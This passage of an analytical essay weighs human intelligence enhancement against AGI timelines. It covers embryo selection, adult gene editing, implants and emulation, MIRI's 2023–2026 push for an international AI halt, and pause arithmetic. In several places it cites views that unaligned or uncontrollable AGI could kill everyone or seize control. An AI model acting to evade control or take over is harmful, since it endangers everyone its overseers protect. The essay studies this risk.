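The lead time for any of these methods includes developing the method, the pregnancy, the child's upbringing and their training. Spending money can substantially shorten only the development. Pregnancy takes nine months. Upbringing and training overlap, since a gifted teenager can study advanced mathematics, but even Terence Tao was about 21 when he finished his doctorate. A few prodigies might contribute at 15, but most would need until at least 20.

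How long the method will take to become available is the hardest part to estimate. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a median forecast of 2033, from users of the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first birth from a laboratory-made egg or sperm. The dates below are based on that forecast and on Branwen's guess of 2030 to 2040 for synthetic genomes, and they are rough and mostly optimistic.

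| Method | First births | Those children turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embryo selection | 2027 | 2047 |
| Choosing among hundreds of embryos | 2033 | 2053 |
| Ten rounds of repeated selection | 2038 | 2058 |
| Synthetic genomes | 2030 to 2040 | 2050 to 2060 |

The date for repeated selection allows six months for each round and assumes that the technique is reliable as soon as the first baby is born. That is optimistic, because the first parents to use it will probably be infertile couples who need one healthy egg, not the thousands that a breeding programme needs. Some advocates are more hopeful about editing. Around the start of 2025, one who works at a gene-editing company guessed that scientists could create exceptionally intelligent children within five to eight years. Those children would turn 20 between about 2050 and 2053.

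More money would help develop the methods. The same advocate complained that a promising project to turn stem cells into embryos had stalled for lack of $4 million to test it in primates. But even if a large programme made every method work tomorrow, the first children born through it would not turn 20 until 2047.

Safety testing could push these dates back considerably. Mice grow up in weeks, so researchers can quickly check whether laboratory-made eggs produce healthy animals over several generations, but the same check would take much longer in primates, which need years to mature. If regulators insisted on following the first group of children to adulthood before allowing stronger selection, that would add about 20 years. A programme could avoid this delay by exposing more children to the risk before the results were known, which many people would consider wrong.

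Public opposition looks less likely to cause a long delay than it once did. In older surveys, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey in which 61% were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When asked to choose between two embryos, 1,467 Americans avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Willingness to screen for a risk may not carry over to repeated selection for exceptional intelligence. But an alignment programme might need only a few hundred willing families, in any country that allowed it.

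Soares forecast an 85% chance of AGI by 2070. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that AGI arrives after 2058, when the first children born through repeated embryo selection would turn 20, is about one in four. Allowing them ten more years to solve alignment reduces this to about one in six, which is close to the odds for emulation. This estimate doesn't include the chance that the biology fails or that the children can't solve the problem either.

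Starting embryo selection in 2014 would have given little useful head start on the years children take to grow up, because the polygenic scores of the time offered a gain of less than three IQ points and no laboratory could make a human egg. A programme could have paid for better genetic data and stem cell research, which might have brought enhancement forward by several years. Given what AI experts were forecasting in 2014, that would have been a reasonable bet.

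One of the most active advocates of germline engineering conceded in 2026 that it is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. The advocate still recommends it, partly because AGI may take longer and partly because methods for enhancing adults might not be ready any sooner.

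## Estimates of the time to enhance living adults

An adult alignment researcher already has the training that a child from a selected embryo would need about 20 years to get. If a method could make that researcher much smarter, the only delay would be the time needed to develop it, so adult enhancement is the one biological route that could fit a ten-year timeline. Brain implants now let paralysed people control a computer, but nobody has shown that implants or any other method can make a healthy adult far more intelligent.

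Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had moved from alignment research to human enhancement, surveyed the options in 2024 in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. His target was people seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. A method for adults might not have to raise intelligence by all seven, because a project could choose whom to enhance. Someone with an IQ of 145 is already three standard deviations above average, and three more would put them among the eight or so most intelligent people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares want people more intelligent than the existing geniuses, so the project would have to start with someone more exceptional or find a stronger method.

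### Drugs and brain stimulation

Benson-Tilsen dismissed drugs as "weaksauce". A reader commenting on the overview thought drugs belonged on the list anyway, but knew of none that did much beyond making people more alert.

This fits Shulman's 2013 warning that natural selection had probably already made the easy gains in human intelligence. But the argument has loopholes. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been a handicap when food was scarce, but the extra energy use would hardly matter now.

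Stimulating the brain with magnetic fields or ultrasound might remove something that holds a person back. Benson-Tilsen doubted that it would improve anyone's best thinking, since people already think at their best some of the time without it.

He was more interested in signalling molecules, which switch whole groups of genes on or off. The right ones might return an adult brain to its childhood state, in which learning is easier. Nobody knows which molecules would do this, and he had not looked into the idea enough to say whether it made sense. By adulthood the brain has cut many of its long-range connections, perhaps irreversibly, and drugs that forced brain cells to grow could cause seizures or tumours.

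### Editing genes in the adult brain

The most detailed proposal is *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (Denecke and Korpan, 2023). Denecke and Korpan had been more interested in embryo selection, but turned to editing adults' genes partly because progress in AI suggested that AGI might arrive before embryo selection could help.

The treatment would inject tiny bubbles of fat into a vein, like those in the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Each bubble would carry instructions for a gene editor and a guide to the stretch of DNA it should change. Brain cells would absorb the bubbles and build the editor, which would then change their DNA. Newer editors change DNA without cutting through both strands, which makes them much less likely to kill the cell than the original CRISPR method. As in embryos, each edit would add only about 0.2 IQ points, so a large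 gain would take hundreds or thousands of edits.

Denecke and Korpan also estimated how much of an embryo's gain an adult would get:

- about half of the edits would succeed in an average brain cell;
- each variant would have half its normal effect, because some genes matter only while the brain is developing;
- the editors could reach about 90% of the variants, and 98% of the variants lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins, where mistakes are less dangerous;
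- unwanted changes would cancel about 5% of the benefit.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 21%. With the genetic data available in 2023, edits that would add at most 30 IQ points in an embryo would add about six in an adult.

The second factor is mostly a guess. About 84% of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, which is encouraging. But the activity of one gene that helps young neurons develop falls about 80-fold between the second trimester of pregnancy and age 27, so editing it in an adult would probably do nothing. A sceptical reader thought adults might keep only 1% to 20% of the effect. At 10%, the six-point gain shrinks to little more than one point.

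Denecke and Korpan thought 2,500 edits could plausibly add more than 100 IQ points if researchers had better data, with intelligence tests and DNA from three million people. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for adult editing was two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points, which would still be extremely useful for someone already brilliant.

Denecke and Korpan could find no example of a human cell with more than 31 different edits, and the cell with 31 was a laboratory type that is unusually easy to edit. If half of those edits succeeded and each had half its normal effect, they would add about 1.5 points. Patients could have repeated doses only if their immune systems tolerated them.

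Getting the editors into the brain may be harder than making the edits. The liver traps most of the bubbles that carry them, and the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most large molecules out of the brain, blocks the rest. One laboratory had carried chemotherapy drugs across the barrier by attaching a small protein to the bubbles, but it was targeting the brain's support cells, not its neurons. A manager at a laboratory that engineers immune cells told GeneSmith, who published the proposal under that pen name, that choosing and making edits was relatively easy but delivering the editors inside a living body was hard. In 2026 an adviser to a fund for human enhancement was still asking whether anyone had a good way to speed up delivery research.

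Denecke and Korpan planned to start with cells in a dish, then move to mice and cows. Breeders already have good polygenic scores for milk production, so editing adult cows would test the biggest unknown in the proposal, which is whether changing many genes after development alters a complex trait. Denecke and Korpan did not expect companies to run this test because it has no obvious medical use. Trials in chimpanzees and in people with a brain disease would follow, and enhancement would come last.

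They budgeted about $795,000 for the first year and gave themselves a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years. Even if they succeeded, human trials would only start in about 2028. By 2025 the two were also writing about repeated gene editing for embryos, according to *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a reading list on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

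### Transplanting brain tissue

Surgeons could instead add cells to a brain. Benson-Tilsen described growing at least 100 million neurons in a laboratory and implanting them. Researchers have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage, and there is some evidence that clumps of human brain tissue can connect to a mouse's brain.

Extra cells might not make a healthy brain smarter. In one experiment, mice that received human support cells learned better, but mice that received the same kind of cells from other mice did not. The benefit apparently came from the cells being human, and a human patient already has human support cells. Scientists might avoid this problem by transplanting gene-edited cells, but that would add the problems of editing to those of surgery.

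A commenter on the overview who had spent several years researching enhancement thought implanting tissue would be even harder than Benson-Tilsen supposed. When people grow new connections after an injury, faulty wiring sometimes makes them worse, and badly connected neurons do more harm than missing ones. Extra neurons might also help little if communication between distant parts of the brain is what limits thinking.

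### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces have much better results in humans than the other methods, but only in restoring lost abilities. In January 2024 a surgical robot sewed electrodes into the brain of Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down, had used a stick in his mouth to tap a screen. The implant let him move a cursor by thinking.

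*Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) reports that people who cannot speak have gone from spelling out single letters to producing conversational text and natural-sounding speech. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corp received approval in Europe to sell an implant that restores vision to blind people. These devices greatly help patients, but they replace abilities that most people already have.

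Olson (2026) wrote in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Musk wants implants to help humans keep pace with superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build such AI, wants to put off having children until implants can augment the children's intelligence.

Nobody knows what a computer should send to a brain to make it think better, so Benson-Tilsen preferred to connect parts of the brain to each other with wires and let the neurons learn to use the new links. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that such connections are valuable. But he wrote in *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) that neurons may already be working near their limit, or that the brain may already make all the connections it can use.

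He thought a major effect would probably require more than a million connections, while existing implants provided fewer than 10,000. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Linking two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections, so he thought it was worth trying, though he wasn't sure it would make either person better at hard philosophical problems.

An advocate of implants for alignment researchers put the requirement much higher in 2026, at a few hundred million connections. The leading companies' devices have a few thousand at most, which is enough to control a cursor or decode speech. Hundreds of millions would require fibre-optic cables and probably a cooling system running through the skull. Merge Labs is aiming for that density without the cables or cooling system, but the advocate thought its technology was at least a decade away with a lot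 of help from AI, and 30 years away without it.

Ultrasound could read the brain without surgery. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presented a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. Aleph says a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while ultrasound can record a million separate points across it. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that another company, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. But these systems read blood flow, and reading a brain more accurately does not make it smarter. In a comment on *We have to Upgrade*, Shulman wrote that the bottleneck was more likely to be how fast humans think than how fast they can communicate.

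### Fifteen years to an upgrade, six to losing control

In *We have to Upgrade* (March 2023), the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb estimated that brain-computer interfaces could give people a useful upgrade in about 15 years, with very wide error bars. He expected AGI to arrive in three or four years and humans to lose control of it two or three years later, so the upgrade would come about nine years too late. He wanted more money and talent to go into interfaces, and hoped AI would develop more slowly than he expected.

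Some readers thought 15 years was far too optimistic. One gave it practically no chance, arguing that even if a method already made chimpanzees much smarter, adapting and testing it for humans would take about 15 years. The reader could imagine enhancement within 30 years given radical breakthroughs, but expected superintelligence to come first in most scenarios where science moved that fast.

Another commenter made a decision similar to the one people attribute to MIRI. When he thought AGI was 80 to 100 years away, he went into neuroscience to work on enhancing human intelligence, which he hoped would take 15 to 30 years. A few years into his doctorate, he came to expect AGI sooner. He also found that universities put many obstacles in the way of research on enhancing healthy people, and raised his estimate for enhancement to 50 to 75 years. He left for machine learning and later AI safety.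 Because both estimates had changed, shorter AGI timelines explain only part of his decision. By 2023 he thought a pause of about 20 years was needed, and that extra effort would do more to lengthen the pause than to speed up the research.

### Are adult methods faster than embryo methods?

One advocate of germline methods doubts that adult methods would arrive sooner and expects them to take decades, mainly because researchers would be starting with so little evidence.

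Geneticists can learn from the genes people already have, but nothing comparable exists for adult treatments. A researcher might wait a year for a result from one volunteer, and it would be hard to interpret because people improve on intelligence tests with practice. Even if the treatment improved the volunteer's brain, they might take years to develop better ways of thinking. Researchers can test a treatment's safety in animals, but they have no good animal test for the kind of intelligence that matters here.

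Adult brains are also harder to change. They have lost much of their childhood flexibility, and the processes that help a growing brain adjust to an unusual gene have stopped. The skull, the blood-brain barrier and the immune system all hinder treatment, whereas a laboratory can work on a single cell in a dish.

This is a strong argument against expecting a quick success, but it compares one promising embryo method with a whole field of undeveloped methods for adults. A surprising result in adults could change that comparison within a few years, whereas any embryo method has to wait more than five years for the children to grow up.

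Money could therefore shorten the adult route more than the embryo route, if a workable method exists. Suppose adult enhancement needs 30 years of research at the present pace, and a crash programme could cut that to 12 by running many experiments at once. Enhanced researchers could then start work in 2038, nine years before the first children from an embryo programme could turn 20. The germline advocate said he would probably drop his own work to join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and would have some hope of success.

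No such project exists. In 2026 one philanthropic fund planned to give between $2 million and $4 million to all kinds of human enhancement. Investors put far more into brain implants, but an implant that lets a patient move a cursor doesn't need a million electrodes. Medical companies might solve gene delivery while looking for a treatment for Huntington's disease, but they have little reason to test whether thousands of edits would make a healthy person smarter.

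The main problem with enhancing embryos is delay, which would matter much less if AGI were due in 2100. The main problem with enhancing adults is feasibility, so someone who looked at the adult methods in 2021 could reasonably have passed them over without any view on when AGI would arrive.

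## MIRI's turn to a halt on AI and to human enhancement, 2023 to 2026

In September 2021 Yudkowsky asked what a delay was for if everybody died at the end of it. By the spring of 2023 his answer was that governments should halt AI and people should use the time to become smarter, though he expected neither to happen. MIRI's leaders have recommended this combination since, but MIRI has described the halt in far more detail than human enhancement.

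### An exception for biology

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the largest computing clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. They would also have to be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that refused to join.

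If Yudkowsky could have written the laws freely, he would have made one exception to the halt, letting developers train AI solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as they kept it away from internet text and stopped before it could talk or plan. He would drop this exception immediately if it complicated an agreement. The article does not connect the exception with human enhancement, but in an interview the next day, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wanted AI for biology because it might help make people smarter.

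Yudkowsky answered his critics in two addenda, neither of which mentions the exception. In the first, he argued that every law ultimately rests on force and that honest advocates should admit it. In the second, he denied proposing nuclear strikes. He said he meant that a coalition should destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

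In 2006 Yudkowsky had argued that halting a technology would usually take unanimous agreement, which he called impossible. In 2023 he still thought that some countries would not sign up voluntarily, but he thought a coalition of nuclear powers could enforce a ban on them. He did not expect the nuclear powers to do it. He wrote that he had spent twenty years looking for other options because he doubted that this one existed.

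Yudkowsky told Patel that he had assumed a halt on AI had no popular support. Then friends reported that people outside the technology industry, on first hearing about the danger, often concluded that maybe nobody should build AGI. He thought it would be foolish not to at least say what ought to happen.

### Enhancement as a long shot

Patel asked whether anyone had a plan for solving alignment during a pause of a few years. Yudkowsky replied that a few years would not be enough, and that he hoped for human intelligence enhancement. He did not think there would be time for genetically engineered humans, "but maybe?" This passing remark is more direct about the lack of time than any of his known statements from 2020 to 2022. He gave no dates and seems to have been describing the world he expected, in which nobody stops AI for long.

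He said people on a sane planet would shut AI down and work on enhancement. As things stood, he could only suggest "Hail Mary passes", desperate attempts with little chance of success. One was to put people in brain scanners and show them a light whenever they reasoned backwards from what they wanted to be true, to teach them to stop. Another was to scan a brain, run it as an upload, and upgrade it or speed it up. He called such methods quite dangerous, though far less lethal than AI. He also suggested training chatbots to be consistently smart and kind and releasing a billion of them on Twitter.

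Training adults in scanners would avoid the twenty-year wait for children to grow up, but he offered no evidence that it would work. The idea does show that he wanted more from enhancement than higher IQ. People can score very highly on intelligence tests and still rationalise, so raising IQ alone might not help much. Muehlhauser had made a similar objection in 2013.

In TIME, Yudkowsky had guessed that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least thirty years, about half as long as researchers had needed to build the AI of 2023. He went further in *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get*, a short post from the same year, writing that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough and that people would need intelligence augmentation first. His reason was that today's civilisation and its academic bureaucracy cannot tell real alignment work from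 bogus work.

If he is right, a halt alone would achieve little. The working time W in the inequality L + W < T would be more than 50 years for ordinary researchers, and it might never end, because people who can't recognise a solution don't know when they have found one. Enhancement would then be necessary, not just a way to speed up the work. But he did not argue for this at any length, and his blaming academic bureaucracy suggests that better institutions might catch bogus work without any change to human brains. A bad institution might also ignore even the most brilliant people.

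### MIRI's new strategy in January 2024

Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive a few months earlier, announced in January 2024 that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He wrote that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in a technical solution, in which aligned AI would help stop the spread of dangerous AI. It had since become less hopeful that anyone would find such a solution in time, and more hopeful that governments would act.

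GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected, and a poll of MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI. The public and politicians had also reacted more sensibly than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most-read page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he knew of no plan with better odds.

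Human enhancement appeared only in a footnote, which was much blunter than anything in the 2020 update. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They thought people should pursue cognitive enhancement first, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

Soares also argued that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to move forward with AI, whereas emulation and enhancement carry much lower risks and have clearer criteria for success. His claim about emulation and enhancement is easy to accept for a gene therapy, since doctors can examine the patients and psychologists can test them, but harder to accept for an emulation, which could seem normal at first and then drift away from the original person.

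Bourgon noted that people at MIRI differed in how much hope they had for this plan. One colleague added a dissent from the whole new strategy, arguing that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research and doubting that regulation would have much success within one to three years. The dissent did not cover enhancement. Soares and Yudkowsky had publicly endorsed enhancement, but MIRI had not started a programme to bring it about.

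Yudkowsky had set up a prediction market on how AI might turn out well, and its traders took a similar view to his. Their leading answer at the time was a worldwide halt long enough for people to develop human enhancement, uploading or something similar.

One reader asked MIRI why people shouldn't start working on uploading immediately. Waiting for a pause to begin before training any researchers would be wasteful if the pause turned out to be short or fragile. Another reader replied that uploading and serious enhancement were many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years off. That is a good reason not to rely on enhancement instead of a halt, but it does not answer the point about preparation, because each year of useful research done beforehand would shorten the pause needed by a year.

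### The interview of January 2025

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in January 2025 in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview with Daniel Faggella for The Trajectory. According to a LessWrong reader's summary, Yudkowsky focused on human cognitive limits and humanity's poor record of getting new projects right on the first try.

Not all readers were convinced that enhancement would fix this. One doubted that somebody with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another replied that the plan was to design an AI that shared human goals and so did not need controlling. That describes the plan fairly, but the designers would still have to know that they had succeeded before the AI became smarter than they were. Yudkowsky hopes that sufficiently enhanced people would know, but nobody can test this until such people exist.

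The reader who summarised the interview suggested that if overoptimism is the main problem, an organisation could require itself to be extremely certain before acting. That would be much easier than engineering geniuses, but it would help only if the organisation could judge its own certainty, which Yudkowsky thinks people cannot do.

### "Not a plan" for 2028 or 2032

In the online supplement to their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call human enhancement "a highly leveraged option" that deserves much more investment. They describe it as the most promising of several things to try after shutting AI down. Several biotechnology researchers have told them about promising near-term approaches, and they think AI built only for biotechnology might speed up the work, much as Yudkowsky had hoped in 2023. They are not experts in the biology, but they offer to introduce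 researchers to funders.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032" and that it cannot run alongside AI development. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so they could not win a race to build aligned superintelligence in six years. Even if somebody used AI to raise people well past Einstein's level during the race, Yudkowsky and Soares think those people probably couldn't solve alignment under that much pressure.

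This claim is stronger than the claim that enhanced children would arrive too late. Even if a treatment for adults worked tomorrow, making the lead time L almost zero, Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect the plan to fail without a halt, because W would be too long. They therefore want to close the frontier AI companies first, and they invite people who dislike enhancement to support that too, leaving the debate over whether to ban or subsidise enhancement for later.

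Some people worry more about what the enhanced humans would do. In the discussion of MIRI's new strategy in 2024, one reader argued that even the nicest person might accidentally wipe out everyone else if uploaded, made superintelligent and run for millions of subjective years. Another proposed uploading many people with different values and improving them slowly, so that nobody got far ahead. The first replied that the uploads would still be smarter than the people trying to control them.

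The plan in the book's supplement avoids the extreme version of this danger, because it stops well short of superintelligence. The enhanced researchers could still seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that preventing this by choosing altruists, enhancing them slowly and giving them a good institution would be more feasible than having companies grow a superintelligence with incomprehensible drives, not that it would be easy.

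That comparison is convincing, but their conditions suit adults much better than embryos. A project can choose adults who have behaved well for decades and can stop the treatment if they change. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic, and an edited genome gives a child its full advantage from birth. A germline programme would have to wait until the children grew up and then admit only those it trusted.

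Selecting embryos for kindness might not solve this either. Yudkowsky warned Patel that selecting for one trait also changes others that go with it. He expected strange things to happen to people bred to be nicer than anyone who had ever lived, because they would be outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle.

### How long should a halt last?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the halt favoured by MIRI's governance team. Governments would first build an "off switch", the laws and technology needed to stop AI development, and later use it. The halt should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries".

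Barnett and Scher mention human enhancement and brain emulation in one of their roughly 400 research questions, as possible ways to make humanity wiser and more capable. They suggest that during a long halt, an international scientific project might develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously. They would also allow narrow AI for biology and medicine. Yudkowsky and Soares think enhancement is what makes a halt worthwhile, or nearly so, while Barnett and Scher leave most of that question for later.

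MIRI's treaty proposals concentrate on stopping AI. The draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, illustrates what a ban might contain. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. The agreement's main text never mentions human enhancement.

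Scher and colleagues want the agreement to allow a halt of decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Before governments lifted the restrictions, alignment researchers might have to spend years solving problems and reach a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the AI.

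These conditions don't require the people judging a solution to be smarter than today's researchers. That is sensible if today's experts can recognise a solution. If Yudkowsky is right that they can't, the experts might all agree on a bad one, and governments would lift the halt just before the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

A halt might also end too early. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both pauses would be too short for a child born through an embryo programme to reach school age.

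Even a worldwide limit on computing power would become less effective over time. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train when the ban begins would take 10^22 a little over four years later, and somebody could train it without approval. After 20 years it would take 3.5 billion times fewer operations, few enough for a gaming computer to perform in under a minute. The trend probably wouldn't last that long, but a halt long enough to raise a generation of researchers has to stop research on algorithms as well as limit chips. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

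A commenter on the January 2025 interview could barely see a route to any ban, and saw none that would stop reckless groups from building AGI within ten or twenty years. A child conceived at the start of a twenty-year ban would be 19 when it ended. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers such doubts by calling for strict monitoring and enforcement, and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents.

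The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than fifty years, but several countries have built nuclear weapons in that time, and MIRI thinks one superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict whether their safeguards would work, and warn that governments might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves for fear that someone else was already doing so in secret. MIRI has shown in some detail what a lasting halt would require, but has given much less reason to expect one to last 30 years.

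A long halt would have drawbacks even if it held. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad permanent regime as medium under their own plan, because central control of computing power could help a government rule by force. Scher and colleagues reply that the race to superintelligence is worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a good reason to prefer a halt to a race, but it does not help in choosing between a halt of ten years and one of forty.

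During a halt, people would also die of diseases that a friendly superintelligence might have cured. Yudkowsky replies in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that an unaligned superintelligence would kill the same people, and that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI can continue without superintelligence.

The main alternative to enhancement is to have AI do the alignment research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports some restraint but argues that learning to make automated alignment researchers safe is well worth the effort, even if alignment is difficult. A commenter on the treaty similarly argued that smarter AI assistants would help, as would extra time, and that Scher and colleagues had blurred the difference between needing a decades-long halt and possibly needing one. If automated researchers worked, a pause of a few years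 might be enough, rather than one long enough for enhanced children to grow up.

Scher and colleagues think relying on AGIs to solve alignment would be an irresponsible gamble. The first AGIs may be unable to solve it quickly and may not be trustworthy or controllable, while more capable ones would be more dangerous. Human enhancement avoids that danger by using human brains, but requires a much longer halt.

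Bourgon was still arguing for restraint in May 2026, in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). According to its description, the programme covers what people can learn from germline engineering, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons about holding back a technology. Germline engineering is an awkward example for MIRI because the world's reluctance to edit embryos is both some evidence that a halt on AI is possible and an obstacle to one of the main methods for producing smarter people.

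American politicians have also begun to propose halts. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the four proposals is law.

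## How the verdict depends on the AGI date and the length of a pause

A human-first route that takes 40 years looks hopeless if AGI is due in five years and fairly promising if AGI is due in 50. For dates in between, it helps to do some arithmetic. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, meaning that AGI has the same chance h of arriving in any year if it has not arrived before. Suppose a route needs D years, counting both the lead time L and the years of alignment work W. It then finishes before AGI with probability

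(1 − h)^D.

If governments halt AI completely for p of those years, the exponent falls to D − p.

### Two MIRI forecasts, with and without a pause

In 2021 Soares gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2070, which leaves a 15% chance that 49 years pass without it. If the chance of AGI arriving each year is a constant h, then (1 − h)^49 = 0.15 and h is about 3.8%. A 25-year route then has a 0.962^25, or 38%, chance of finishing before AGI. The 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers had a median of nine years. Treating that as a single forecast, (1 − h)^9 = 0.5 and h is about 7.4%.

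An immediate 20-year pause would leave five dangerous years for a 25-year route and 20 for a 40-year route.

| Forecast | Years the route needs | Chance of finishing before AGI | Same, with a 20-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2021 | 25 | 38% | 82% |
| Soares, 2021 | 40 | 21% | 46% |
| MIRI poll, 2023 | 25 | 15% | 68% |
| MIRI poll, 2023 | 40 | 5% | 21% |

These numbers are illustrative and depend on the assumptions. For example, the hazard is probably not constant. If it started at zero and rose steadily, but still gave an 85% chance of AGI by 2070, a 25-year route would have a 61% chance of finishing before AGI instead of 38%. So two people could accept Soares's forecast and still disagree about whether enhancement was a good bet. The poll's median is also not one person's probability distribution. One of the researchers answered 52 years, so a combined forecast would probably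 give a higher probability to a late AGI.

The hazard might also jump when a pause ends. Chip factories could keep running during the pause, leaving developers with a large stock of unused computing power (a hardware overhang) when governments let them train again. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower total existential risk if AI accounts for much of that risk, but that an overhang or a war could make AI itself more dangerous. If the hazard tripled after the 20-year pause, the 25-year route's chance of finishing in time would fall from 82% to 56% on Soares's forecast, and from 68% to 31% on the poll's. A route that finished during the pause would avoid the jump, so a pause slightly longer than the route would help much more than one slightly shorter.

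A plan's chance of finishing before AGI also depends on how long the alignment work takes. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), a post on Benson-Tilsen's blog, models a plan in which people first invent a way to amplify intelligence. For the next 20 years, the amplified people have no chance of solving alignment. They then have to complete ten successive stages of research, which take an average of two years each. If the amplification method already existed, the plan would finish before AGI 13.5% of the time at a hazard of 5%. Leaving out the ten research stages would raise that figure to 36%.

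### The routes compared

The next table applies the same arithmetic to the routes, starting from 2026. It allows ten years of alignment work for enhanced people and two for emulations, because emulations might run at about five times human speed. The emulation dates are Schons's optimistic estimate of the late 2040s and Sandberg's median of 2064. Repeated embryo selection could produce 20-year-olds by about 2058. For adults, the table uses invented figures of 12 years of research in a crash programme and 30 years at the present pace. Each AGI date is a median, so AGI has an even chance of coming sooner.

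| Route | Years needed | AGI in 5 years | 15 years | 30 years | 50 years | 5 years, plus a 20-year pause | 5 years, plus a 40-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult enhancement, crash programme | 22 | 5% | 36% | 60% | 74% | 76% | 100% |
| Emulation, optimistic date | 24 | 4% | 33% | 57% | 72% | 57% | 100% |
| Adult enhancement, present pace | 40 | under 1% | 16% | 40% | 57% | 6% | 100% |
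| Emulation, Sandberg's median | 40 | under 1% | 16% | 40% | 57% | 6% | 100% |
| Repeated embryo selection | 42 | under 1% | 14% | 38% | 56% | 5% | 76% |

If AGI is about five years away, a 20-year pause makes the fast routes likely to finish before it arrives but barely helps the slow ones. A 40-year pause makes every route likely to finish in time. Repeated embryo selection still has about a one-in-four chance of finishing too late, because it needs two years more than the pause provides and AGI has a 13% chance of arriving in each of those years.

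The verdict also depends on how well the pause is enforced. If secret projects kept the hazard at a tenth of its usual level throughout the 40 years, embryo selection's chances would drop from 76% to 44%, which is still far better than without a pause.

### When feasibility matters more than time

Every percentage in the table assumes that the method works on schedule and that the people it produces solve alignment. The overall chance of success is therefore

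P(in time) × P(method works) × P(its people succeed).

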